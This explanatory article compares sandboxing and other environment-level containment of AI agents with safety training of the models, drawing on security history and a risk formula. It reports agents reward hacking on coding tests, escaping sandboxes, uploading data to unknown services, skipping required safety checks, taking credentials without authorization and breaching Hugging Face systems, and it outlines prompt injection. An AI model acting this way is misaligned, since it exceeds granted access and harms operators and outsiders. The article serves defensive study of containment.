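# Secure execution environments for AI agents, compared with safety work on the models themselves

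## What an agent's execution environment is and where the idea of containment comes from

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files or calling web services. The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness passes it information, reads its replies and carries out the actions it requests. Those actions take effect in an execution environment, which consists of the machine, files, network, credentials and services available to the code the agent runs. People can try to make an agent safe by working on the model, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests, or by working on the environment so that the agent cannot carry out harmful actions. Work on the environment is older. Much of its vocabulary dates from the 1970s, when operating-system designers had to let people who did not trust each other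 share one computer.

### From the model's output to the network

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces one request through a family of open-source assistants modelled on OpenClaw. These assistants run on the user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. In the example, a user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. A gateway first checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The harness then builds the model's input from the request, the chat history, descriptions of the available tools and stored notes such as the user's location. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness parses that text, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches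 its step limit.

Below the harness, the model's requests pass through software that has nothing to do with AI. To write the spreadsheet, the harness starts a process, which calls the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware) to open a file. The kernel checks whether that process may write there and grants or refuses the request. To fetch the forecast, the process requests a network connection. A firewall or a proxy (a program that traffic must pass through) can check the destination against a list. The weather service then checks the credential sent with the request. None of these checks depends on why the model requested the file or the forecast.

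| Point on the path | What happens | Limits that can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The harness assembles the request, documents and tool descriptions | Rules on who may write to the agent; filters on what it reads |
| Model | The model produces its next output | Training; written instructions |
| Output | The harness receives the text | Classifiers that flag harmful requests |
| Tool call | The harness turns the text into an action | A fixed list of tools; checks on their arguments |
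| Operating system | A process opens files or starts programs | File permissions; sandboxes |
| Network | Traffic leaves the machine | Egress control: a rule on which destinations or operations the code may reach |
| Remote service | The service checks a credential | Credentials that permit only a few operations |

Environment-level controls belong in the last four rows. They are limits enforced by software outside the model, and they hold whatever the model outputs, as long as that software works. Model-level safety acts further up, through training, instructions, classifiers and similar measures that change what a model tends to do or catch its bad outputs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account published in May 2026, makes much the same distinction, with the environment setting a hard boundary on what the agent can reach and measures on the model shaping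 only its tendencies.

Where a control sits does not always determine whether it is environment-level or model-level. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier checks commands before they run. The classifier belongs with model-level safety, even though it sits between the working model and the operating system, because it is a second model that guesses whether a command looks risky, and some risky commands get through. A permission prompt is a hybrid, because the harness reliably stops and waits, but the protection then depends on whether the person who clicks "allow" has read the request.

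A check in the harness can also be weaker than its position suggests. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents and found that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who takes control of that code may therefore take control of the check as well. The agents' written safety rules are weaker still, because they are in text files that the harness feeds to the model, and later text can override them.

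### Sandboxes and their near namesake

A sandbox is an execution environment that gives the code inside it access only to listed resources. Sandboxes vary in strength, from restrictions on a single process to whole virtual machines. Containment means using controls in the environment to keep the effects of an agent's actions within a chosen boundary. An escape occurs when an agent reaches something its sandbox was meant to deny it. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has.

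A sandbox usually contains the code that the agent runs. The model often runs on its developer's servers, and the harness may be inside or outside the sandbox. Anthropic has tried both arrangements with Claude Cowork, its desktop product for office work. Cowork at first ran the harness and the code together inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A failure at start-up then made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness out and left code execution inside. It judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controlled which files and network destinations the code could reach.

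A "secure execution environment" can also be confused with a trusted execution environment, a hardware feature with the opposite purpose: it protects the code inside from the host. The processor shields a region of memory so that even the machine's operating system cannot read it, and it can give a remote party evidence of which program is running there. A company might use one to run a valuable model on a rented server without letting the server's owner copy it. This protection does not restrain the code inside. An agent running in protected memory can still delete a customer's files through a web service, and the host has a harder time seeing what the agent is doing. A system can combine the two kinds of protection by nesting one inside the other, but a system that has one does not necessarily have both.

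### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents into three categories by where the harm starts. The first is user misuse, in which the person in charge directs the agent to do something harmful, from malice or carelessness. For example, an employee might tell the agent to get around a security check they find annoying. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test they were supposed to solve. The third is outside attack. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, or passes them through its user, to turn the agent to the attacker's purpose. The introductory file of a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub, for instance, may contain instructions that a stranger wrote for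 the agent. Attackers can also use conventional software attacks against the harness or the proxy.

Each source calls for a different remedy in the model. Training against misuse teaches it to refuse some of its own user's requests, and training against injection teaches it to ignore commands in documents. Better judgement about what the user wanted would help against misbehaviour. A limit in the environment applies to all three. If a password never enters the sandbox, code in the sandbox cannot send it anywhere, whether the attempt comes from a careless user, an over-inventive model or an attacker. But the limit also blocks a user who has a good reason to need the password.

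### The reference monitor

Environment-level controls share an origin in a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted to process secret and unclassified information on the same computer for users with different clearances. No system on the market could do this safely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel. Until then, the usual defence had been a barrier around the computer and everyone cleared to use it. This was useless against what the panel called a malicious user, who has a legitimate account and can write and run any kind of program. The defence has to operate where programs execute and restrict each program to the data and other programs that its user is allowed to access.

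The panel built this defence on the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of permitted uses. The list is like a table with a row for every subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for every object (whatever a subject acts on). Each cell contains the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute.

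Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that puts this idea into practice:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, the mechanism no longer protects anything.
2. The system must always invoke it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to satisfy the other two requirements itself.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works in all cases.

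The second requirement leads to what later engineers called the trusted computing base: all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security boundary to hold. This base can be far larger than it looks. The study's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or print anything, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the operating system counted as part of the monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. Test teams had also broken into it repeatedly, and no known team had yet failed in such a test. Anderson thought such tests offered little reassurance, because a team's failure to break in would leave the system's security unknown.

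The adversary in this study is a person who plans, looks for flaws and writes programs to exploit them. The three requirements still apply when the confined party is intelligent, so they carry over readily to agents. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to the untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, and the tools to system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel. They observe that in many agents of the OpenClaw type, the model and harness share a single zone of trust, and security policy is written partly as advice to the model. Such advice meets all three 1972 requirements poorly, because later text can override it, nothing forces the model to consult it before each action, and a large language model cannot be tested completely.

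The study also stated the limits of a reference monitor, which depends on the system having correctly identified its users, on working hardware, and on other measures to protect the building and the communication lines.

### Confinement and least privilege

A reference monitor governs which data a program may read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the separate problem of what a program does with data it is allowed to read. In Lampson's setting, a customer gives private data to a service, a program written by someone else, which needs the data to do its work. The service can harm the customer in two ways. It may do the work badly, which leaves evidence in the form of wrong results, or it may pass the data to the service's owner, which generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller.

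An agent that reads a user's mail to answer it is a service in Lampson's sense. Lampson noted that the service may also need protection from the customer, since it may be proprietary or hold private data of its own. Trusted execution environments now address that need. Lampson set that problem aside and listed the ways a program might leak information. Some leaks run through storage that another program can read later. Others use legitimate channels, such as the bill, which has to reach the service's owner and whose amount can encode a message. The rest use covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared machine.

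Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of this, but Lampson thought that rule quite impractical because even ordinary reading and writing involves the operating system. His more workable rules let a confined program call others if they too are confined or if the customer trusts them. The customer must also be able to dictate what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Lampson warned that the overhead might be high and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Steven Lipner was more pessimistic about the overhead in his 1975 reply, according to lecture notes from Purdue University. He thought storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones appeared to cause an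 unreasonable loss of performance.

Lampson had a less demanding alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage, which was to cap the amount of information that the covert channels can carry. A cap of a few bits seems harmless if the program leaks an arbitrary scrap of the data. But Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a strategic agent can use those bits to leak the most damaging fact available, so a small leak no longer implies small harm. This contrast with 1973 may be slightly overstated, since a dishonest owner could always have written such a preference into the code. A planning program, however, can choose what to leak after it has seen the data, even if nobody foresaw what the data would contain. Lampson's strict rules apply to any program, but the inference from little leakage to little harm assumes a program that does not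 plan.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew a set of design principles from the experience of the period. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and every user should have only the access that the task needs. Saltzer's earlier version, which Seamons (2017) reproduces in his course slides, applied only to programs and privileged users. Another principle is that access should be denied unless someone grants it, which is how a sandbox works. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against focusing too narrowly on protection mechanisms. They thought that mechanisms which are logically impossible to defeat were especially likely to produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

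Least privilege makes a milder assumption, that someone knows what the task needs before the program starts. For a payroll program, they can find this in the specification. But an agent picks its steps as it goes, and Pirch and colleagues note that the same "skill", a written description of how to reach some goal, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Whoever writes the list of permissions therefore has to guess which ones the agent will need. Extra permissions weaken the protection, but the agent can't finish the job if a necessary one is missing.

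### Boxes, oracles and Bostrom's division

Debate about confining an artificial intelligence began with the idea of a system that plans, and may plan better than the people confining it. The "AI box" in this debate is an isolated computer with a narrow channel to the people outside. Much of the argument concerned those people, because a sufficiently persuasive system might convince someone to let it out even if the box were technically secure. Critics also argued that an AI that knows nothing of the human world may be easy to contain, but few people would have a reason to build one.

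*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the tightest useful form of containment, an "oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this raises considerable difficulties. Lampson's note helps to explain why. His confined program can return any output to its caller, and an oracle's caller is the person at risk. A misleading answer is the first of the two injuries Lampson described, work done badly, and he saw no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program. He took some comfort in the fact that wrong results leave evidence, but that evidence is less help to a customer who is asking because he cannot work out the answer himself.

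A commercial agent is barely contained compared with an oracle. Its buyers want it to send email and change files, so its boundary has to let through actions as well as answers.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided the methods for controlling an advanced AI into two groups. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes them as capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which tries to give it goals in the human interest. Danaher lists four methods of capability control. Boxing confines the system, and incentive design places it in an environment that gives it reasons to cooperate. Stunting limits its abilities or the information it can get, and tripwiring tests it for signs of danger and shuts it down if they appear. Bostrom thought that methods of either kind had to be in place before a system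 became superintelligent.

Boxing is the forerunner of today's environment-level controls, and training a model to behave well is a form of motivation selection. In other cases, Bostrom's division between capability control and motivation selection differs from the division between environment-level controls and work on the model itself. A classifier that halts an agent at a suspicious command works like a tripwire, which Bostrom counts as capability control, but it can miss things as any trained model can. Stunting a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data also limits its capability, but without any boundary outside the model. Bostrom classified measures by whether they change a system's powers or its aims. For an agent with a shell and a network connection, it is more practical to ask whether the limit still holds when the model produces the worst output it could.

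## The case for limiting damage as well as making failure rarer

A limit that holds against a model's worst output is worth imposing only if bad outputs keep occurring and can do serious harm. Anthropic believes both are true of its own agents. It divides the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do.

### How often and how badly

Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. In the spring of 2025, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. A year later such access was routine, and the company's developers got more done with it. Restricting agents also means losing work they could have done, and that loss grows as they become able to do the work of a person or a whole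 team. Anthropic concludes that companies have strong reasons to deploy agents if they can make the products safe, and that the engineering problem is how to limit the damage an agent can do.

Independent tests support the claim about likelihood, with some qualifications. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two sets of tasks simulates a customer-service desk where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. A language model checked the records for broken rules, such as changing a booking without proof of the customer's identity. The newest models broke considerably fewer rules than the older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But agents that could complete a task still often failed when they repeated it, and an overall score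 for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly in two years. The tests also did not include deliberate attacks.

The possible damage grows as agents gain access and ability. Someone has to grant access, and an operator can take it back. Ability comes with the model, and it changes what an agent can do with the access it already has. Microsoft gives an example from its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the picture and read the reply. This was only a test image, but the same steps could have sent customer data to an unknown third party's server. A less capable agent would probably have reported that it could not read the file.

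In another run, the same agent was told to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. Nobody was attacking the agent in either incident. Microsoft's engineers concluded that better models will make mistakes rarer but won't reduce the damage when one occurs.

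If risk is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the damage it causes, halving the damage reduces risk as much as halving the likelihood, so the choice depends on which is easier. The number of failures also depends on how much work the agent does. A company that cuts its agent's failure rate per task to a tenth and then gives it ten times as many tasks should expect as many failures as before.

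### What a model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability tests, had already given a different reason for looking beyond the model. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argued that a model often lacks the information it needs to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, someone might ask for an email that warns an employee about an urgent deadline and tells her to open an attachment. An honest colleague could send the same text. It is an attack only if the attachment is malicious, and the model isn't given the attachment. To be sure of refusing every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

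They found the same difficulty in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. They concluded that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are the email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses that already protect people from human fraudsters.

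The essay's title is broader than its argument, which is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also made an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they wanted models to refuse to produce. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that some measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had said that aligning models was not useless.

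In the phishing example, more context might help the model judge its user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this would require extensive access to the user's personal information, which would violate least privilege and give thieves a new way to reach that information. The extra context might make failures rarer, but it would make each one more damaging.

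The 2025 essay also applied the argument to misaligned AI, which acts against the intent of its developer or user, and again placed the primary defence downstream of the model. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept to their general position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argued against keeping powerful AI in few hands, because that policy depends on a single chokepoint, and favoured spreading defences across society. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), written after a run of incidents in which agents got out of their developers' control, Kapoor and Narayanan presented their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

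These essays support containment only indirectly. A fraudster who runs his own agent has no reason to sandbox it, and the mail filter that stops him belongs to the victim. Sandboxes help when the person running the agent wants it confined, which covers accidents, model misbehaviour, attacks by outsiders, and misuse by employees whose company sets the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor give good grounds for doubting that safety work on the model is enough, but the defences they prefer mostly reduce the damage a failure does after it has reached the outside world.

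### The expected loss

A formula makes it possible to compare a better model with a better boundary:

L = N · p · [(1 − e) · D_in + e · D_out]

L is the expected loss from N tasks, and p is the chance that the agent fails on any one of them. A failure is an action that does damage, whatever its cause. The chance that a given failure's effects get outside the boundary is e. D_in is the average damage when the effects stay inside, and D_out is the average damage when they get out.

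In a hypothetical example, an agent performs 10,000 tasks and fails on one in a thousand, so the operator should expect ten failures. A failure causes a loss of 1 unit inside the boundary and 10,000 units outside it. The table gives the expected loss for three boundaries, first with this model and then with one that fails a tenth as often.

| Boundary | Loss at p = 0.001 | Loss at p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
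| None (e = 1) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Lets out half of all failures (e = 0.5) | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Lets out one failure in a thousand (e = 0.001) | about 110 | about 11 |

On these numbers, the tight boundary cuts the loss about 900-fold, the better model cuts it tenfold, and the leaky boundary only halves it. Because the better model cuts the loss by the same factor in every row, it saves 90,000 units with no boundary but only 99 with the tight one. An operator with a good boundary may therefore see little reason to pay for a better model, which is sensible only as long as e stays low.

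The result also depends on D_in, the damage a failure can do inside the boundary, which the operator partly controls. When Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after an incomplete set of checks, it was using authority it already had, and a boundary around the agent doesn't prevent that kind of damage. If the agent's permitted access includes something valuable enough to raise D_in from 1 to 1,000, the expected loss with the tight boundary rises from about 110 to about 10,000, even though the boundary leaks no more than before. A boundary this tight is therefore worthwhile only if the operator also keeps most valuable things outside it.

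### Chances that move together

The second column of the table assumes that e stays the same when a better model replaces the old one. Anthropic's experience casts doubt on this. Its less capable models tend to misread situations and make obvious errors. Its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A new model could therefore fail less often while a larger share of its failures escaped.

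In the invented example, if a better model cuts p tenfold but e rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the expected loss falls only from about 110 to about 101. If e rises to 0.02 instead, the expected loss rises to about 201.

An attacker can raise both the chance that the agent fails and the chance that a failure gets out. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 tasks contain planted instructions and the rest are ordinary. The agent fails on 5 percent of the tasks with planted instructions and 0.05 percent of the ordinary ones, which gives about five failures in each group and leaves the average p at 0.001. But one in ten of the failures caused by planted instructions gets out, compared with one in a thousand of the ordinary failures. The expected loss is then about 5,060, whereas a team that had measured e only on ordinary failures would have predicted 110.

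### What the average hides

With the tight boundary, the original 10,000 tasks produce ten failures on average, of which 0.01 get out. In about 99 batches of tasks out of 100, nothing gets out and the loss is around 10, while in the remaining batch the loss is above 10,000. Hardly any operator will see a loss near the expected 110, and most will see no failures get out even if their boundary is several times worse than they think. If a hundred operators each run one such batch, the chance that at least one of them has a failure get out is about 63 percent.

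The average is a fair guide for an operator who can absorb an occasional loss of 10,000, but a poor one if a single such loss would end the business or if the damage falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Rabanser and colleagues also multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, following a 1981 formulation of risk by Kaplan and Garrick. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaved safely 99 percent of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent could otherwise still score well. Their severity scale counts the worst violation only four times as much as a minor one, whereas the ratio in the example here is ten thousand.

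Some terms in the formula are also hard to estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to basing policy on estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The objection applies less to p, which an operator can estimate reasonably well by counting everyday failures. Estimates of the chance of the worst failures, and of the damage they would do, are much closer to guesses.

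One recent case indicates what damage outside a boundary can include. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs a company that sells security for AI, listed consequences beyond the affected machines. These were an investigation by Alabama's attorney general, delayed research, and staff whom OpenAI moved to security, safety and alignment work. The case does not give a value of e for ordinary products, because OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards.

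### The price of a tight boundary

The formula counts only losses, not the value of the work. Suppose each of the 10,000 tasks is worth 1 unit. Without a boundary, the agent produces 10,000 units of value and an expected loss of 100,000, so it isn't worth running. With the tight boundary, the net gain is about 9,890 units. Anthropic makes the same point about deployment in general, arguing that a company that can limit the damage can release more capable agents at acceptable risk. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it judged the potential damage too high.

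Beyond some point, further tightening loses more than it saves. Reducing e from 0.001 to 0.0001 would save another 90 units, but if the stricter rules also stopped one task in twenty, the operator would lose 500 units of useful work. Someone who fears a ruinous loss might still accept that trade, even though it loses more on average. The code-running feature of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, is an example of a tight boundary. Its code runs in a temporary container on the company's servers with no access to the user's own files. This keeps the possible damage very small but also rules out much of what a user might want done.

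A boundary can also make an agent more useful if it replaces a more intrusive safeguard. Claude Code originally asked its user before each risky step. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. After Anthropic added a sandbox where the agent could work largely without interruption, requests fell by 84 percent. Microsoft likewise found that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. But its engineers consider restriction only half the answer, because an agent needs the authority that makes it risky in order to be useful.

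### Attempts and successes

The chance that a failure gets out depends partly on the agent and partly on the wall, so it helps to split it:

e = a · s

Here a is the chance that a failing agent tries to leave the boundary, and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds. An attempt counts whatever the motive, so the agent that uploaded a screenshot to a stranger's server made one when it sent data outside. Anthropic has seen Claude models get out of a sandbox to finish a task, so a can be above zero even when nobody intends harm.

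Very different systems can have the same e. The three systems in the next table all let out one failure in a thousand, and with the earlier invented numbers each has an expected loss of about 110. The last column gives the loss if every attempt starts to succeed.

| System | a | s | Loss if s rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always tries, and the wall is strong | 1 | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| The agent sometimes tries, and the wall is moderate | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 1,010 |
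| The agent rarely tries, and the wall never holds | 0.001 | 1 | about 110 |

The last column matters because s may rise as agents become more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. When s reaches 1, e equals a, and the formula becomes

L = N · p · [(1 − a) · D_in + a · D_out]

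The loss no longer depends on the quality of the wall. For a given amount of work and given damage per failure, it depends only on how often the agent fails and how often a failing agent tries to leave, which are both properties of the model. In the first system, where safety depended entirely on the wall, the loss is back to what it was with no boundary. A model that failed a tenth as often would reduce it to 10,000, and one that also tried to leave in only one failure out of a hundred would reduce it to about 101. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could still reduce D_out, but the people whom a failure might harm control most of those defences.

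The boundary does somewhat affect a. When a login credential expired during an early test, Microsoft's agent obtained a new one without authorization. It would not have needed to if the credential had still been valid. A boundary that blocks necessary work may therefore provoke attempts that a looser one would not, though the model still determines how the agent responds.

An operator who has measured only e cannot tell which row of the table describes the system. To measure s, testers can instruct an agent to escape, which sets a to 1, and count how often it succeeds. To measure a, they have to let the agent do its ordinary work and count every escape attempt, including blocked ones.

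## How isolation limits the files, processes and machines an agent can touch

How often attempts to escape a sandbox succeed depends largely on what the code inside shares with the host machine. Without a sandbox, code shares nearly everything, because it runs with its user's permissions and uses the same kernel as every other program. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel the code uses, a distinction that Willison (2026) highlights in recommending a field guide by Luis Cardoso. Some run the code on the host's kernel under extra rules, while others give it a separate kernel. The most thorough arrangement runs it on another computer.

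### From process sandboxes to separate machines

A process sandbox runs an ordinary program under rules that the host's kernel enforces. The program tries to open files in the usual way, and the kernel blocks any attempt the rules don't allow. macOS includes a tool for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, engineers combine several tools. Bubblewrap gives a program a view of the file system that contains only the folders someone has listed. Seccomp runs a small filter on each system call the program makes and blocks those the filter rejects. Landlock lets a program permanently give up its own access to files. According to the unofficial guide at harness-architecture.pages.dev, OpenAI's coding agent Codex relies on bubblewrap for nearly all its file isolation on Linux and uses seccomp to block network calls.

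The rules also cover every program that the first one starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the reason to set limits in the operating system and not only in the harness. A harness can inspect the command that the model requests, but once that command starts another program, the harness cannot monitor or control what the new program does. An approved tool may therefore run a program that the harness would have blocked.

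A container gives the code its own process list, file system and network settings, and the host caps how much memory and processor time it may use. The code's system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev) points out that all containers on a host therefore share the kernel code that handles network traffic, cached files and memory, so a flaw in that code affects all of them. The article puts the shared code at 40 million lines, and Anderson's panel had considered even a few hundred thousand instructions too many to analyze completely.

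gVisor reduces this exposure by placing a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. When the code requests a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it, and seccomp limits the calls that gVisor may pass on to the host. An attacker would have to take over gVisor and then find a flaw in the few calls that remain. The interception slows down programs that make many system calls, such as large software builds, while pure calculation runs at nearly full speed, according to The Code, a newsletter.

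A virtual machine gives the code its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep the guest out of the host's memory. When the code asks for a file, the guest kernel finds it on a simulated disk, and the host receives only a request to read a block of data. A program that takes over the guest kernel still has to get through the software that simulates the hardware. A microVM such as Firecracker simulates as little hardware as possible, which leaves less software to attack. Kata packages a microVM so that container management tools can run it. Docker chose microVMs for its agent sandboxes because coding agents often need to start their own containers, and it concluded that a container can't safely isolate an agent that does this.

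A full virtual machine works the same way but simulates a general-purpose computer, with more devices and a complete operating system. A physically separate machine shares no kernel, memory or simulated hardware with the computer it protects. The agent's code can reach that computer only over a network or through data that someone carries across.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | What must work correctly | Cost |
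|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The whole kernel and the permitted files | The kernel and the rules | Very little delay |
| Container | The whole kernel | The kernel and the software that sets up containers | Under 1 second to start and about 10 MB of memory for a light one |
| gVisor | A restricted set of system calls | gVisor, its filter and the kernel code behind those calls | Slower system calls |
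| MicroVM | The processor and a few simulated devices | Virtualization hardware and the software that runs the guest | About 125 milliseconds to start and under 5 MB of extra memory for Firecracker |
| Full virtual machine | The processor and more simulated devices | The same, with more device software | 30 to 60 seconds to start and about 4 GB of memory |
| Separate machine | Nothing, apart from any network link | The network equipment and any procedure for moving data | Another computer, and slower exchange of files |

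The figures for light containers and full virtual machines come from one engineer's rough comparison on Docker's blog, and they will differ on other setups. The gap between them still helps explain the appeal of microVMs. Running ten agents in separate full virtual machines, so that each has its own kernel, would take about 40 GB of memory.

This ordering is based more on how much software each design exposes than on measured rates of escape. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with access-control designs on a shared benchmark. A separate kernel also helps only against some attacks. An attacker doesn't need a kernel flaw if planted instructions can direct the agent to a file or connection that the sandbox leaves open. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems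 to find their weaknesses, recommends a separate kernel but doesn't make it mandatory. Its mandatory controls are limits on network traffic, on writing outside the project folder and on changing the agent's configuration files.

### Scoring the strength of a limit

The word "sandbox" covers so many arrangements that it tells a buyer little. In georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* dates to March 2026, each product receives separate scores for seven kinds of protection. These are isolation of the running code, limits on memory and other resources, files, network, credentials, control over particular actions, and records of what the agent did. The strength of each runs from 0 to 4:

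- **0, none.** Nothing enforces a limit.
- **1, cooperative.** The code inside can ignore the limit, opt out of it or reverse it.
- **2, software-enforced.** A separate program enforces the limit. The code inside can't get around it, but the operator can change it from outside.
- **3, kernel-enforced.** The operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session.
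- **4, structural.** The protected thing is absent from the sandbox, or the processor itself enforces the separation. A sandbox with no network device, for example, scores 4 for its network limit.

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a scoring guide, gives a plain container 2, gVisor 3 and a microVM 4 for isolation of the running code. A process sandbox that uses seccomp, Landlock or Seatbelt also scores 3, higher than a plain container, even though both use the host's kernel. The scale measures how hard a limit is to undo, not the size of the shared kernel, so two products with the same score may expose very different amounts of software.

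Separate scores are useful because a product can be strong in one kind of protection and weak in another. The cloud service E2B runs agents in Firecracker microVMs and scores 4 for isolation, but georgebuilds gives it 1 for credentials because the agent can read any secret placed in its environment. The taxonomy addresses such gaps by combining products and taking the higher score for each kind of protection. According to the scoring guide, however, a limit enforced inside a sandbox can't be stronger than the sandbox, because code that escapes the sandbox also escapes the limit.

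The scores are provisional. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all of them come from reading documentation rather than attacking the products. It also criticizes the taxonomy for leaving out what happens after containment fails, such as whether an operator can quickly shut the agent down or replace stolen credentials.

Open-source agents mostly use the weaker forms of isolation. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 public projects, nearly all of them open source. In 17 percent, the agent's tools ran directly on the host with no isolation. Another 45 percent ran them in a separate process with basic resource limits, which provides less isolation than the process sandboxes described above. Another 31 percent used containers, and the remaining 7 percent used WebAssembly, a format for running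 code inside a restricted runtime. Hu used AI agents to help read the source code. People then rechecked 15 of the projects and at first agreed with 94 percent of the recorded details.

Every project that used containers also had a policy engine, software that checks requested actions against written rules. Only 23 percent of the other projects had one. On these figures, roughly half of all the projects had neither. Hu does not claim that either feature causes the other, and the most likely explanation is that teams who take security seriously build both. But policy checks usually could not make up for weak isolation in these projects, because most of those without containers had no policy engine either.

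### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has built three of these arrangements for different users. One is the temporary container that runs code for claude.ai, which uses gVisor. It runs on Anthropic's servers rather than the user's computer, so it mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and other customers. Before launch, Anthropic focused its security review on the software it had written around gVisor, because capable attackers had already spent years testing gVisor and seccomp. Anthropic later found flaws in its own additions, while the standard isolation tools held up.

 

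Claude Code runs on the developer's computer because it needs the developer's files and tools. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands in the sandbox can read files, but they can write only in the project folder and a few other permitted places, and they need approval to reach any network destination.

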